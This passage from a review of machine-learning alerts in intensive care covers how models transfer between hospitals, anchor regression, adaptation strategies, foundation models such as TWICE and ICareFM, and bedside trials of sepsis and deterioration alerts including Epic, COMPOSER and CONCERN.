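The three results for hidden codes are for five-minute steps. The transformer trained on children did as well in adults as one trained on adults, but transfer from adults to children worked less well. This is encouraging, but guessing a hidden heart rate is not a clinical prediction. The researchers trained separate shock models for children and adults, so the results don't show that an alarm built for one group would work for the other.

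The shock results also call for some caution. A precision-recall area of 0.92 with an AUROC of 0.87 is plausible only if shock was very common in the test data, much more common than on a real ward. The shock label was also calculated from heart rate and blood pressure, which were model inputs.

Other evidence on children does not isolate the effect of age. Londschien and colleagues set the Zhejiang database aside as one of their three most unusual. It differs from the others in its country, software and sparse pressure readings as well as its patients' ages, so a loss of accuracy there could not be attributed to age alone.

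The New Delhi experiment isolates one factor relevant to poorer hospitals, the interval between readings. The children stayed the same and only the interval changed, so any fall in the score is due to the interval. But Devadiga and colleagues made the sparse records by taking the median of the monitor's readings in each interval, whereas a nurse who looks at the screen once an hour writes down a single value, which may be a brief outlier. The nurse may also look more often when a child seems unwell.

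## Training for new hospitals and adapting to them

Most ways of restoring a model's accuracy at a new hospital require records of local patients with known outcomes, so the choice of method depends mainly on how many such records the hospital has. It may have tens of thousands, a few hundred, or none that it can use. If it has none, developers must prepare the model in advance, using only data from elsewhere.

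### Anchor regression for hospitals without data

Training on several databases together is the simplest precaution, and the five more elaborate methods that Rockenschaub and colleagues tested added little to it. Londschien and colleagues had more success with anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the sum of squared errors over all training patients as small as possible. Anchor regression adds a penalty for every hospital where the predictions are too high or too low on average. A hospital with n patients contributes

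sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × (sum of errors)² / n

An error is the true value minus the predicted one, so errors in opposite directions cancel in the second sum. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. The "anchor" is the variable that divides the patients into groups, here the database they came from.

Suppose two hospitals of equal size supply the training data, and two models predict lactate. Model A relies heavily on the norepinephrine dose. Because the hospitals use the drug differently, its predictions are on average 0.3 mmol/l too low at one hospital and 0.3 mmol/l too high at the other. Model B relies less on the dose. Its average errors are only 0.1 mmol/l in either direction, but its errors for individual patients vary more. These are the losses per patient.

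| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error at the two hospitals | +0.3 and −0.3 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Average squared error (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Loss with γ = 4 | 0.50 + 3 × 0.09 = 0.77 | 0.54 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.57 |
| Loss with γ = 9 | 0.50 + 8 × 0.09 = 1.22 | 0.54 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.62 |

Ordinary regression would select model A, while anchor regression selects model B when γ is above 1.5. Model B is better for a third hospital whose use of the drug is more unusual. If the average errors there are three times as large (0.9 for model A and 0.3 for model B) and the variation between patients stays the same, the average squared errors are 1.22 for model A and 0.62 for model B. These equal the losses for γ = 9, so this setting prepares the model for a shift three times as large as the one in the training data. However, model B is slightly less accurate than model A at hospitals like the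 first two.

Londschien and colleagues also built a version for boosted trees. Each new tree corrects the remaining errors, with extra weight on each database's average error. The linear method's mathematical guarantee does not extend to trees, and the study included no recurrent or convolutional networks.

Their data covered about 400,000 patients in nine databases. They tested on each of six databases in turn, after training on the other five. They then trained on all six and tested on the remaining three, from Chicago, Zhejiang and Zigong, which they expected to be the most unusual. The models predicted circulatory failure, severe kidney injury, and future levels of lactate and creatinine.

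The anchor penalty did not help everywhere, but in predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead, it reduced the trees' mean squared error by about 1% in eICU, Bern, the older Boston data and Chicago, and by about 3% at the children's hospital in Zhejiang. For kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by about 1% at some targets and 4% in Zhejiang.

To judge whether such small percentages matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model by itself. The penalty roughly doubled that number for several targets. The percentage gain was largest in Zhejiang, but the outside model was least useful there, since fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the improved creatinine model.

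These gains also depend on choosing γ well, and a hospital without data cannot compare values. Londschien and colleagues tried to choose it by leaving out each training database in turn. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider too small for the most unusual databases. Some of the improvement can therefore be identified only after testing on the new hospital's data.

It is unclear why this penalty worked better than the earlier ones. One possible reason is that earlier penalties such as VREx also penalise errors that are larger only because a database's patients are harder to predict. Anchor regression penalises only predictions that are too high or too low on average, however hard the patients are to predict. Londschien and colleagues found that the differences in difficulty between databases were far larger than the change in error from the anchor penalty.

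### How many local patients outside data can replace

Once a hospital has some patients of its own, it can adjust the outside model to them. For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

squared errors on local patients + α × squared distance from the outside weights

If α is large, the weights stay close to those of the outside model. If it is small, the local patients largely determine them.

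One way to adapt boosted trees to a new hospital is to keep the questions in every tree and change only the values at the ends of the branches. Suppose a branch for patients with low blood pressure and high lactate adds 0.30 to the outside model's risk score, while the estimate from local patients is 0.50. If the old value gets 60% of the weight, the new one is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38. Estimating these values requires data from fewer patients than choosing the questions does.

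Londschien and colleagues repeated this with increasingly large random samples of local patients, starting at 25, and compared the results with those of models trained only on the same patients. They describe three regimes.

| Local patients | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Very few | Use the outside model unchanged |
| More | Refit the outside model to the local patients |
| Many | Train on local patients only |

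For eICU, Bern, Amsterdam and the two Boston databases, the outside data helped about as much as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. They stopped helping once the hospital had data from about 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. Salzburg and the three unusual databases benefited less. In Zhejiang, the outside data helped predict lactate or creatinine only about as much as data from 100 local patients.

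The Salzburg database grew by 21,403 patients in nine years. At that rate, a hospital would need about four years to collect 10,000 patients and 21 years to collect 50,000, so many hospitals would spend a long time in the middle regime. The highest figures are uncertain because Londschien and colleagues extended their curves beyond the number of patients available, and Bern and Amsterdam each have fewer than 50,000.

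The boundaries also depend on which outside data are available. When the outside data came only from Boston, they stopped improving the boosted trees of Bohlen and colleagues at just 4,250 Dresden patients.

### Ways to combine an outside model with local records

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared five such strategies for neural networks and split one of them into fine-tuning and retraining. They used 216,536 ICU stays, of which 123,413 came from eICU, 63,425 from MIMIC-IV in Boston and 29,698 from Bern. They trained an LSTM, a plain convolutional network and InceptionTime, a deeper convolutional network with 12 modules, on six-hour stretches of 48 hourly variables.

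| Strategy | What the hospital needs from outside | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | a model | nothing |
| Fine-tuning | a model | only the last layers, using local records |
| Retraining | a model | all weights, starting from the outside model and using local records |
| Local training | nothing | all weights, starting from random values and using local records |
| Domain adaptation | records | all weights, using both sets of records and a penalty for differences between them |
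| Pooled training | records | all weights, using both sets of records as one |

A hospital can often obtain a model more easily than the records behind it, which favours retraining over domain adaptation and pooled training.

Domain adaptation minimises

error at the source + error at the target + λ × difference between their internal values

The internal values are the numbers a network calculates just before its final prediction. Tranchellini and colleagues measured the difference in two ways. CORAL compares how much these values vary and how they vary together. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares how similar patients are within and between hospitals. If the average similarity is 0.6 for two patients from the source, 0.5 for two from the target and 0.4 for one from each, the difference is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. It would be zero if the internal values had the same distribution at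 both hospitals. (Rockenschaub and colleagues used CORAL without any data from the target.)

The study covers four transfers, all to or from Bern. Tranchellini and colleagues did not test transfers between eICU and Boston because the anonymous eICU hospitals might include the Boston hospital. The same doubt applies to other studies that treat those two databases as separate. The LSTM's AUROCs at the target are below.

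| Source and target | Direct use | Local training, 5% of stays | Local training, 20% | Local training, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Bern | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.720 |
| eICU to Bern | 0.647 | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.720 |
| Bern to Boston | 0.642 | 0.589 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Bern to eICU | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.640 | 0.701 |

The LSTM from Bern scored 0.614 in eICU, 0.087 below the local LSTM. About 1,200 stays in Bern, roughly 76 of them with sepsis, were enough to train an LSTM that did about as well there as the one from Boston, which was trained on 51,373 stays. Matching the convolutional network from eICU would take more local stays. It scored 0.689 in Bern, between the local networks trained on 20% of the stays (0.675) and 50% (0.699), or about 4,800 and 12,000 stays. This range is similar to the one Londschien and colleagues found for other tasks.

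Averaged over the four transfers, models used directly scored lower than those fully trained locally, by 0.077 for the plain convolutional network, 0.080 for the LSTM and 0.115 for InceptionTime. InceptionTime had the highest average score when trained locally (0.748) but the lowest when used directly (0.633). Bohlen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with other complex models.

Even the local models predicted sepsis poorly. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 2.1 times that of random ranking for the LSTM trained on all the eICU stays, and 1.5 times for the LSTM from Bern. The task was also somewhat easier than pure prediction, because some hours after the onset of sepsis were labelled positive.

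### Which strategy suits which amount of data

Tranchellini and colleagues averaged the scores over the transfers and the three kinds of network, then ranked the strategies.

| Local stays for training | Best strategy by AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by pooled training |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
| More than 32,000 | Pooled training |

With at most 10% of the local data, retraining and pooled training improved the AUROC by up to 14% over fine-tuning and using the model directly. With 20% to 50% of the data, domain adaptation did 3% to 8% better than retraining and fine-tuning, and its results varied least. In the largest group, local training had the best area under the precision-recall curve, and retraining had the best AUROC only for the plain convolutional network.

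The ranking for large hospitals is weaker evidence than it appears, because only Boston and eICU have more than 32,000 training stays, and in both cases the outside data came from Bern, the smallest database. Bern had so few patients that its data could hardly add much. A large hospital might benefit more from an outside collection larger than its own.

The advantage of domain adaptation over pooled training is also hard to interpret. During domain adaptation, the researchers repeated the smaller dataset until it matched the larger one, so both hospitals carried about equal weight. Pooled training merged the records without this balancing, so the larger database dominated. Some of the benefit may come from the balance between hospitals rather than the penalty. Pooled training with equal weights would have separated the two effects.

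Chance also affects these scores. The Bern test set contained only 170 stays with sepsis, and the LSTM trained there scored slightly higher with half of the training stays (0.728) than with all of them (0.720). Differences of one or two hundredths in a single transfer therefore mean little. The boundaries of 8,000 and 32,000 stays were chosen for convenience, and Tranchellini and colleagues say they could shift depending on the quality of the labels and how common sepsis is.

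If other hospitals cannot share their records, federated training may be an alternative to pooling them. Usually, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the updated weights to a central computer, which averages them and sends the result back. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records*, researchers tried this with 122,251 intensive care hospitalisations from two Chicago health systems and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Across 12 prediction tasks, federated training kept most of the accuracy of training on pooled records.

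### Why fine-tuning did poorly

Tranchellini and colleagues do not say why fine-tuning did worse than retraining, but the design of the two methods suggests a reason. Both began with the same outside model, but fine-tuning froze the early layers and changed only the last ones, which turn patterns in the record into a risk. If a variable behaves differently at the new hospital, the early layers may no longer detect the right patterns, and the last layers can't recover information that the early layers have lost.

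Between Boston and Bern, 18 of the 48 variables showed medium or large differences, compared with 16 between eICU and Bern and only seven between Boston and eICU. But statistical tests found the most significant differences between Boston and eICU, probably because those databases are so large that even tiny differences become significant.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because retraining also used slower weight changes and more dropout. Both were meant to keep the network from memorising the local patients, and they may have contributed to its success.

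The finding does not apply to everything that researchers call fine-tuning. Many use the term for any further training of an existing model, including updating all of its weights, which Tranchellini and colleagues call retraining.

Some differences between databases should be fixed before training. Band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others. Tranchellini and colleagues suspect that laboratories reported them differently. Converting the values to the same unit would be simpler and safer than relying on a network to learn the conversion from a few hundred patients.

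### Pretraining on large collections

The strategies above adapt a model built for one task. Researchers first train a foundation model on a large collection of records without labels for a particular task, a step called pretraining, and then use it for many tasks. Most recent examples are transformers. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety or effectiveness* accepts that such a model could improve generalisation in critical care, but notes that only a handful of the hundreds of published machine learning models have been used at the bedside.

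*PULSE-ICU* pretrains a transformer on irregular sequences of clinical events and supports 18 prediction tasks, which a hospital can switch on separately. The paper reports that the model stays accurate when some variables are unavailable, and suggests that pretraining reduces the need to develop a separate model for each hospital. Adding a new kind of task would still require changes to the model.

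In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther pretrained a transformer on several databases and then trained it further on one they had left out. It predicted death better than models without pretraining, particularly when the new database supplied only about 10,000 samples. In both papers, then, the main benefit is easier adaptation, which still requires data from local patients.

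The source of the pretraining data matters too. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* compared models pretrained at Stanford, at the SickKids children's hospital in Toronto and on MIMIC. The Stanford model outperformed the SickKids model on MIMIC and the MIMIC model at SickKids. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because moving a model between SickKids and MIMIC also moves it between children and mostly adult patients.

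### Simulating a patient's future

In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on the ICU records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. (A different group studied kidney injury in Bern.) They converted each hospital stay into a sequence of codes. One code might stand for a heart rate measurement, the next for a value in the highest tenth, and a third for a pause of 15 to 30 minutes. The network learned to predict each code from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

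To make a forecast 24 hours into an ICU stay, TWICE generates 50 possible continuations of the record. The predicted risk is the share of continuations in which the event occurs, leaving out those that stop before the outcome is clear. If 12 of 48 usable continuations include the start of ventilation, the risk is 25%. The same 50 continuations can be used to estimate the risk of many different events, without training a separate model for each one.

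The researchers compared TWICE with 144 supervised configurations, which were trained directly on the labels for each task. The best of these used boosted trees on summaries of the previous 24 hours. On 19 tasks at the home hospitals, the mean AUROC was 0.836 for TWICE, 0.834 for the boosted trees, and 0.782 for the best supervised model that processed the record as a sequence.

Lyu and colleagues then tested both models, without retraining them, on about 5,000 stays from each of MIMIC-IV and eICU. These are the mean AUROCs for the 17 tasks they could score in every dataset.

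| | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWICE | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Best supervised model | 0.829 | 0.741 | 0.734 |

TWICE scored 0.029 higher in eICU (uncertainty range 0.011 to 0.048), but the small difference in MIMIC-IV could be due to chance. Pretraining on more than a hundred thousand patients therefore reduced the fall in performance in eICU but not in MIMIC-IV, and TWICE still scored 0.07 to 0.09 lower than at its home hospital. MIMIC-IV comes from another hospital in the same city, so a model's performance can fall substantially even at a nearby hospital.

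The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm from differences in patients and clinical practice, because the researchers did not convert procedures, imaging orders, note types or diagnoses from the outside databases. Both models therefore had to work without inputs they had used in training. The researchers also had no locally trained model for comparison, so a hospital cannot tell from these results how much accuracy it would lose by choosing TWICE over a model of its own.

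On other patients at the home hospitals, generating more and longer continuations raised the forecasts' mean AUROC by 0.029 to 0.034, while making the network 6.8 times larger raised it by 0.023. Generating fifty continuations took about 12 seconds per stay on one high-end processor. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the number of continuations at other hospitals, so it is unknown whether generating more would also help there.

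### When the opposite treatment looks right

Lyu and colleagues also simulated treatments that a patient had not received, by inserting an order into the record and comparing the resulting continuations with ones generated without it. They used several controls to check whether TWICE had learned what a drug does or only which patients receive it.

Some results were encouraging because they showed that TWICE did not treat every order as a sign of severe illness. In patients with high potassium, insulin raised the predicted chance of dangerously low blood sugar within six hours by 3.1 percentage points, and no other drug tested in these patients raised it by more than 0.6 points. Low blood sugar is a known side effect of insulin. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect any of the measured values within hours, changed the forecasts by at most 0.6 points.

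The next control compared the right treatment with one that should make the problem worse. Insulin lowers potassium, while potassium chloride raises it.

| Order for a patient with high potassium | Change in the chance that the next potassium within four hours is below 5.5 mmol/l |
|---|---|
| Insulin | +1.8 points |
| Potassium chloride | +1.3 points |

The wrong drug moved the forecast in the same direction as the right one, and by nearly as much. Lyu and colleagues tested four such pairs of treatments, and the opposite treatment did not make the predicted problem worse in any of them.

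Confounding by indication is the likely cause. Doctors rarely give potassium chloride to a patient whose potassium is truly high. If a doctor orders it after a high result, they may have concluded that the result was false, for example because red blood cells burst in the sample and released potassium. The next result then tends to be normal. TWICE would learn that a normal result follows the order, although the drug did not cause that result.

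The same problem can make a useful drug look harmful. For patients with low blood pressure, adding norepinephrine lowered the transformer's predicted chance that the next pressure would be at least 65 mmHg by 1.4 points. It lowered the prediction of a simpler boosted-tree model by 14.7 points, so the transformer did not create the problem and may have lessened it.

Changes in how often staff take measurements can explain only some of these results. Sugar and insulin each made another blood sugar test more likely, which changes the set of continuations that count. But when the researchers lowered ventilated patients' oxygen supply, the predicted oxygen saturation rose, even though nearly all continuations included a new reading.

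They also imitated a trial in which the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated patients with COVID-19. The trial had a death rate ratio of 0.64, while TWICE predicted a risk ratio of 0.95, or almost no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up times differed and TWICE had no access to virus test results.

This weakness also matters for ordinary forecasts at other hospitals, where doctors may order the same drug for different reasons. More patients from the same health system would let a model learn more precisely what a drug order means there, but would not make that meaning valid elsewhere.

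### How far scale can go

In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) pretrained their model, ICareFM, on records from many hospitals in the US, Europe and China. The records cover 650,000 stays and contain over a billion measurements.

ICareFM learns to predict when a measurement will cross a threshold. For example, at the end of hour 2, Mrs Keller's mean arterial pressure is 73, and it first falls below 65 in hour 4. The crossing time is already in the record, so nobody has to label it. From many such examples, the model learns general patterns in how patients change over time. Burger and colleagues report that it can then predict events it was not specifically trained to predict, at hospitals not included in its training data, and that it outperforms conventional models and other recent foundation models.

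The most useful result for a hospital, reported by Londschien and colleagues, is that quadrupling the outside data improves accuracy about as much as doubling the local data. They also report that ICareFM, used without adaptation, is worth data from several thousand local patients. If 650,000 outside stays were worth 5,000 local patients, the rule implies that 2.6 million stays would be worth about 10,000.

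| Outside stays | Equivalent local patients |
|---|---|
| 650,000 | 5,000 |
| 2.6 million | 10,000 |
| 10.4 million | 20,000 |
| 65 million | 50,000 |

The nine public databases described earlier contain fewer than 500,000 stays in total, far fewer than the last row requires, and the rule may not hold for that many stays. The rule also counts all outside stays equally, although a thousand stays from a hospital similar to the target would probably help more than another thousand from Boston.

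ICareFM may still help large hospitals if they adapt it. In August 2026, Moritz Fuchs, one of the model's developers, gave a talk hosted by CAIM, the medical AI centre in Vienna, on an evaluation at the Robert Bosch hospital in Stuttgart. According to the talk's abstract (CAIM, 2026), the evaluation covered seven tasks, and an adapted version of ICareFM did better than local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. The abstract does not give the size of the advantage. In the study by Londschien and colleagues, outside data no longer helped with that many local patients. Their outside models were boosted trees or linear models trained on fewer patients than ICareFM, so better pretraining may have raised the number of local patients at which outside data stops helping.

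The evidence so far suggests that training on larger collections of records reduces the number of local patients a hospital needs, but does not eliminate the loss of accuracy at a new hospital. If an unadapted model performs as well as one trained on 5,000 local patients, it is a clear improvement for a hospital with 500, but a hospital with 20,000 could train a better one itself. The hospitals with the fewest records may also differ most from those in the large collections, and so benefit as little from these collections as the children's hospital in Zhejiang did.

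## What happened when alerts were used on patients

An accurate alert helps patients only if staff respond to it and the response helps them. Hospitals have tried several alerts on patients. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the most widespread one before anyone outside the company that sells it had published a test of it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, not a recurrent or convolutional network, and it scores patients throughout the hospital. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives their results for about 38,500 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

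| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC in Michigan | 0.63 |
| AUROC according to Epic and its partners | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% |
| Share of all patients who set off an alert | 18% |

The model flagged almost one patient in five and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model but missed by clinicians.

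Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was low. A low threshold would suit a rapid response team, which assesses deteriorating patients around the hospital, while doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but reduce sensitivity to below 33%.

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise, and the two sides also dated its onset differently.

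In 2022 Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that uses boosted trees and that each hospital can tune on its own records. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the two on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new version.

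| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, scored once per visit | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised version was better than the first at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The first version had failed a similar evaluation in the study by Kamran and colleagues.

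False alarms remain a problem, as staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis if an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, which ruled out 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients. When Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy in a silent run, its advance warnings came a median of two hours before sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

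### Which systems have reached patients

Recurrent and convolutional networks are rare among the alerts that researchers have tested in real care, and so are tests in intensive care.

| System | Kind of model | Where it ran | Strongest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | logistic regression | whole hospitals | randomised, in one emergency department |
| TREWS | machine learning, not a neural network | five hospitals | cohort |
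| COMPOSER | neural network, neither recurrent nor convolutional | two emergency departments | before and after |
| Sepsis Watch | recurrent network | emergency department | pilot |
| Epic Deterioration Index | regression | 11 hospitals | before and after |
| Shimabukuro and colleagues' sepsis alert | neither recurrent nor convolutional | intensive care | randomised |
| NAVOY Sepsis | convolutional network | intensive care | randomised, to measure accuracy |
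| CONCERN | boosted trees | 53 wards and 21 ICUs | randomised |
| Keim-Malpass and colleagues' risk display | regression | cardiology ward | randomised |

### Studies without randomisation

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, comes from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a version that raises an alert only after it detects a sign of organ dysfunction, then prompts a clinician to judge whether the patient has sepsis. It raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

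In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for patient differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Among patients whom the system also marked as high risk, it was 4.5 points lower, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The same article reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells the technology.

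All these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast and slow responses to alerts, not care with and without them. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that the clinicians' behaviour determined which group a patient belonged to. A doctor may take longer to confirm an alert when the case is confusing and the ward is overstretched, and patients in that situation might do worse whether or not the hospital had TREWS.

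COMPOSER went live in December 2022 in two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego. It is a feed-forward network, without recurrence or convolution. If a patient's data differ too much from its training data, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk, which had cut false alarms by 75% in earlier work. The alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month and chose to notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases.

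*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the model's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

| Patients with sepsis | Before | Forecast without the alert | Actual, with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

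While the alert was in use, mortality was 1.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 3.5) below a statistical forecast based on the season, the mix of patients and recent trends. That difference corresponds to 22 lives. But mortality fell by only 0.8 points compared with the earlier period. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated benefit, depend on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the alert ran mostly in winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse.

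The alert could also have changed who counted as having sepsis, since the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the alert led doctors to test and treat milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved nobody. However, lactate and organ dysfunction at onset were the same in both periods, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two departments.

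Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, is a recurrent network. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a six-month pilot in the emergency department, where the system updated its risk estimates every hour. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk. The review reports that treatment improved, but the percentages it gives are from before the launch, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours. Boussina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Duke had not yet reported any patient outcomes. A later study tested the model's accuracy in four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health.

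The largest recent study of this type covers 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates a patient's risk of serious decline every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest risk category, the software notified the rapid response team directly. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) gives the results for 23,132 high-risk patients.

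| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a call to the rapid response team | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase. The raw figures give a 24% fall in the odds of death, and the researchers report an 18% fall after adjusting for risk, so about a quarter of the fall reflects a change in the patients' risk. The adjustment cannot remove the effect of other improvements in care over the same period. The hospitals also trained their staff as part of the programme.

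Gabriel Escobar and colleagues published a study with a stronger comparison in 2020. Nineteen US hospitals introduced an alert for ward patients at different times, so hospitals still waiting for it could serve as controls. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores. According to Taj and colleagues, patients who set off the alert were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals without it, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. This design accounts for improvements that reached all 19 hospitals at once, but not for other differences between early and late adopters.

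### Small randomised trials in intensive care

Shimabukuro and colleagues published a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in 2017. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* describes the trial's 142 patients as adults in medical-surgical ICUs. When the algorithm detected severe sepsis in a patient in the experimental group, it alerted the care team to assess that patient.

| | Alert | Control |
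|---|---|---|
| Patients | 67 | 75 |
| Died in hospital | 9.0% | 21.3% |
| Average stay | 10.3 days | 13 days |

The percentages correspond to six deaths in the alert group and 16 in the other. One more death in the alert group would have made the difference statistically insignificant in a simple test. Small trials that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because a modest effect would not have reached significance. A fall in mortality of more than half would be extraordinary for a treatment, and even more so for an alert that only suggests someone look at the patient.

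NAVOY Sepsis is the closest match to the models in the earlier sections. *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* (Persson, Östling and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which uses convolutional networks and was trained on MIMIC-III. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) tested it on 305 ICU patients from outside that dataset, in Malmö, Sweden. The system made predictions for every patient, but staff received alerts for only one of the two randomised groups.

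Hiding the predictions in the control group makes the test of accuracy fairer, because alerts that doctors see can affect whether sepsis is recorded. A correct warning looks false if it leads a doctor to prevent sepsis, and a false warning can look correct if it leads the doctor to order a culture, which is part of the definition of sepsis. The trial's main objective was to test accuracy, and the trial was far too small to show whether alerts save lives. A trial needs about 1,450 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 16%.

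### CONCERN

The largest trial tested CONCERN, which uses boosted trees to predict deterioration within 24 hours. It relies mainly on nurses' observation patterns, such as how often they check a patient and when they add notes that the rules don't require. It shows the risk as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in.

Such patterns partly reflect what staff already suspect, and CONCERN uses them to show doctors what nurses suspect. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, nurses may notice a change in a patient's colour or alertness and record their concern without anyone acting on it.

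In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not. The units were in four hospitals across two health systems in the northeastern US, and each system took part for a year. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The hazard ratio below compares the rates at which an event occurs in the two groups, so 0.64 means the rate was 36% lower with the icon.

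| First event during the stay | Icon shown (33,024 admissions) | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |

Patients in the icon group also had shorter stays, averaging 6.6 days rather than 7.2. Cardiac arrests did not differ significantly. NEJM Clinician reports mortality of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because by chance the usual-care group contained 12 ICUs and the icon group only nine, and patients die more often in ICUs. The adjusted hazard ratio, which accounts for this imbalance, implies about one fewer death per 300 patients.

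The way the researchers counted deaths is a greater concern. Their analysis stopped at each patient's first event, so if a patient was transferred unexpectedly to intensive care and died there, the death is not among the 181 or the 265. The icon group had 128 more unexpected transfers. If a fifth of those additional patients died, the icon group's total would be missing about 26 deaths, and the recorded difference between the groups was 84. This way of counting could explain part of the benefit but probably not all of it. The icon group also had fewer patients whose first event was sepsis, which biases the comparison the other way.

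Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had received a comfort-care or do-not-resuscitate order before any event. Doctors often write these orders during a stay, and if a red icon prompted them to do so earlier, the exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the icon group. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

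### Trials on wards and in emergency departments

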